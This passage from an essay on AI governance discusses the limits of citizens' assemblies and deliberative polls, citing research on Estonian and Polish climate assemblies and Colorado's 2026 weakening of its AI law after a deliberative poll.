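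Assemblies also have trouble getting results. Kangro found in *The Impact of Deliberative Participation in Central and Eastern Europe* that climate assemblies in Estonia and Poland changed how people thought, and what participants and institutions could do, more than they changed decisions. Deliberation was easiest to organize locally, where governments have the least power to change the whole system. This is a problem for AI because the decisions that bear on extinction risk are national or international. The political scientist Welp (2026) argues in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism* that such forums don't restore trust in politics either. A well-run assembly may still be worth having for its proposals, but it probably won't win back the 39 percent of Americans who trust neither party on AI.

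Colorado's legislature had no obligation to respond to the deliberative poll on its AI law. In May 2026, seven months after the poll, lawmakers weakened the law and delayed it again. Companies will no longer have to disclose how their AI systems help make decisions such as hiring and lending. They will only have to tell people they are using such a system and give them a chance to appeal, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). A government that wanted more from deliberation could commit in advance to answering each recommendation publicly, and could ask participants a few months later whether they still held the views they had at the end of the poll.
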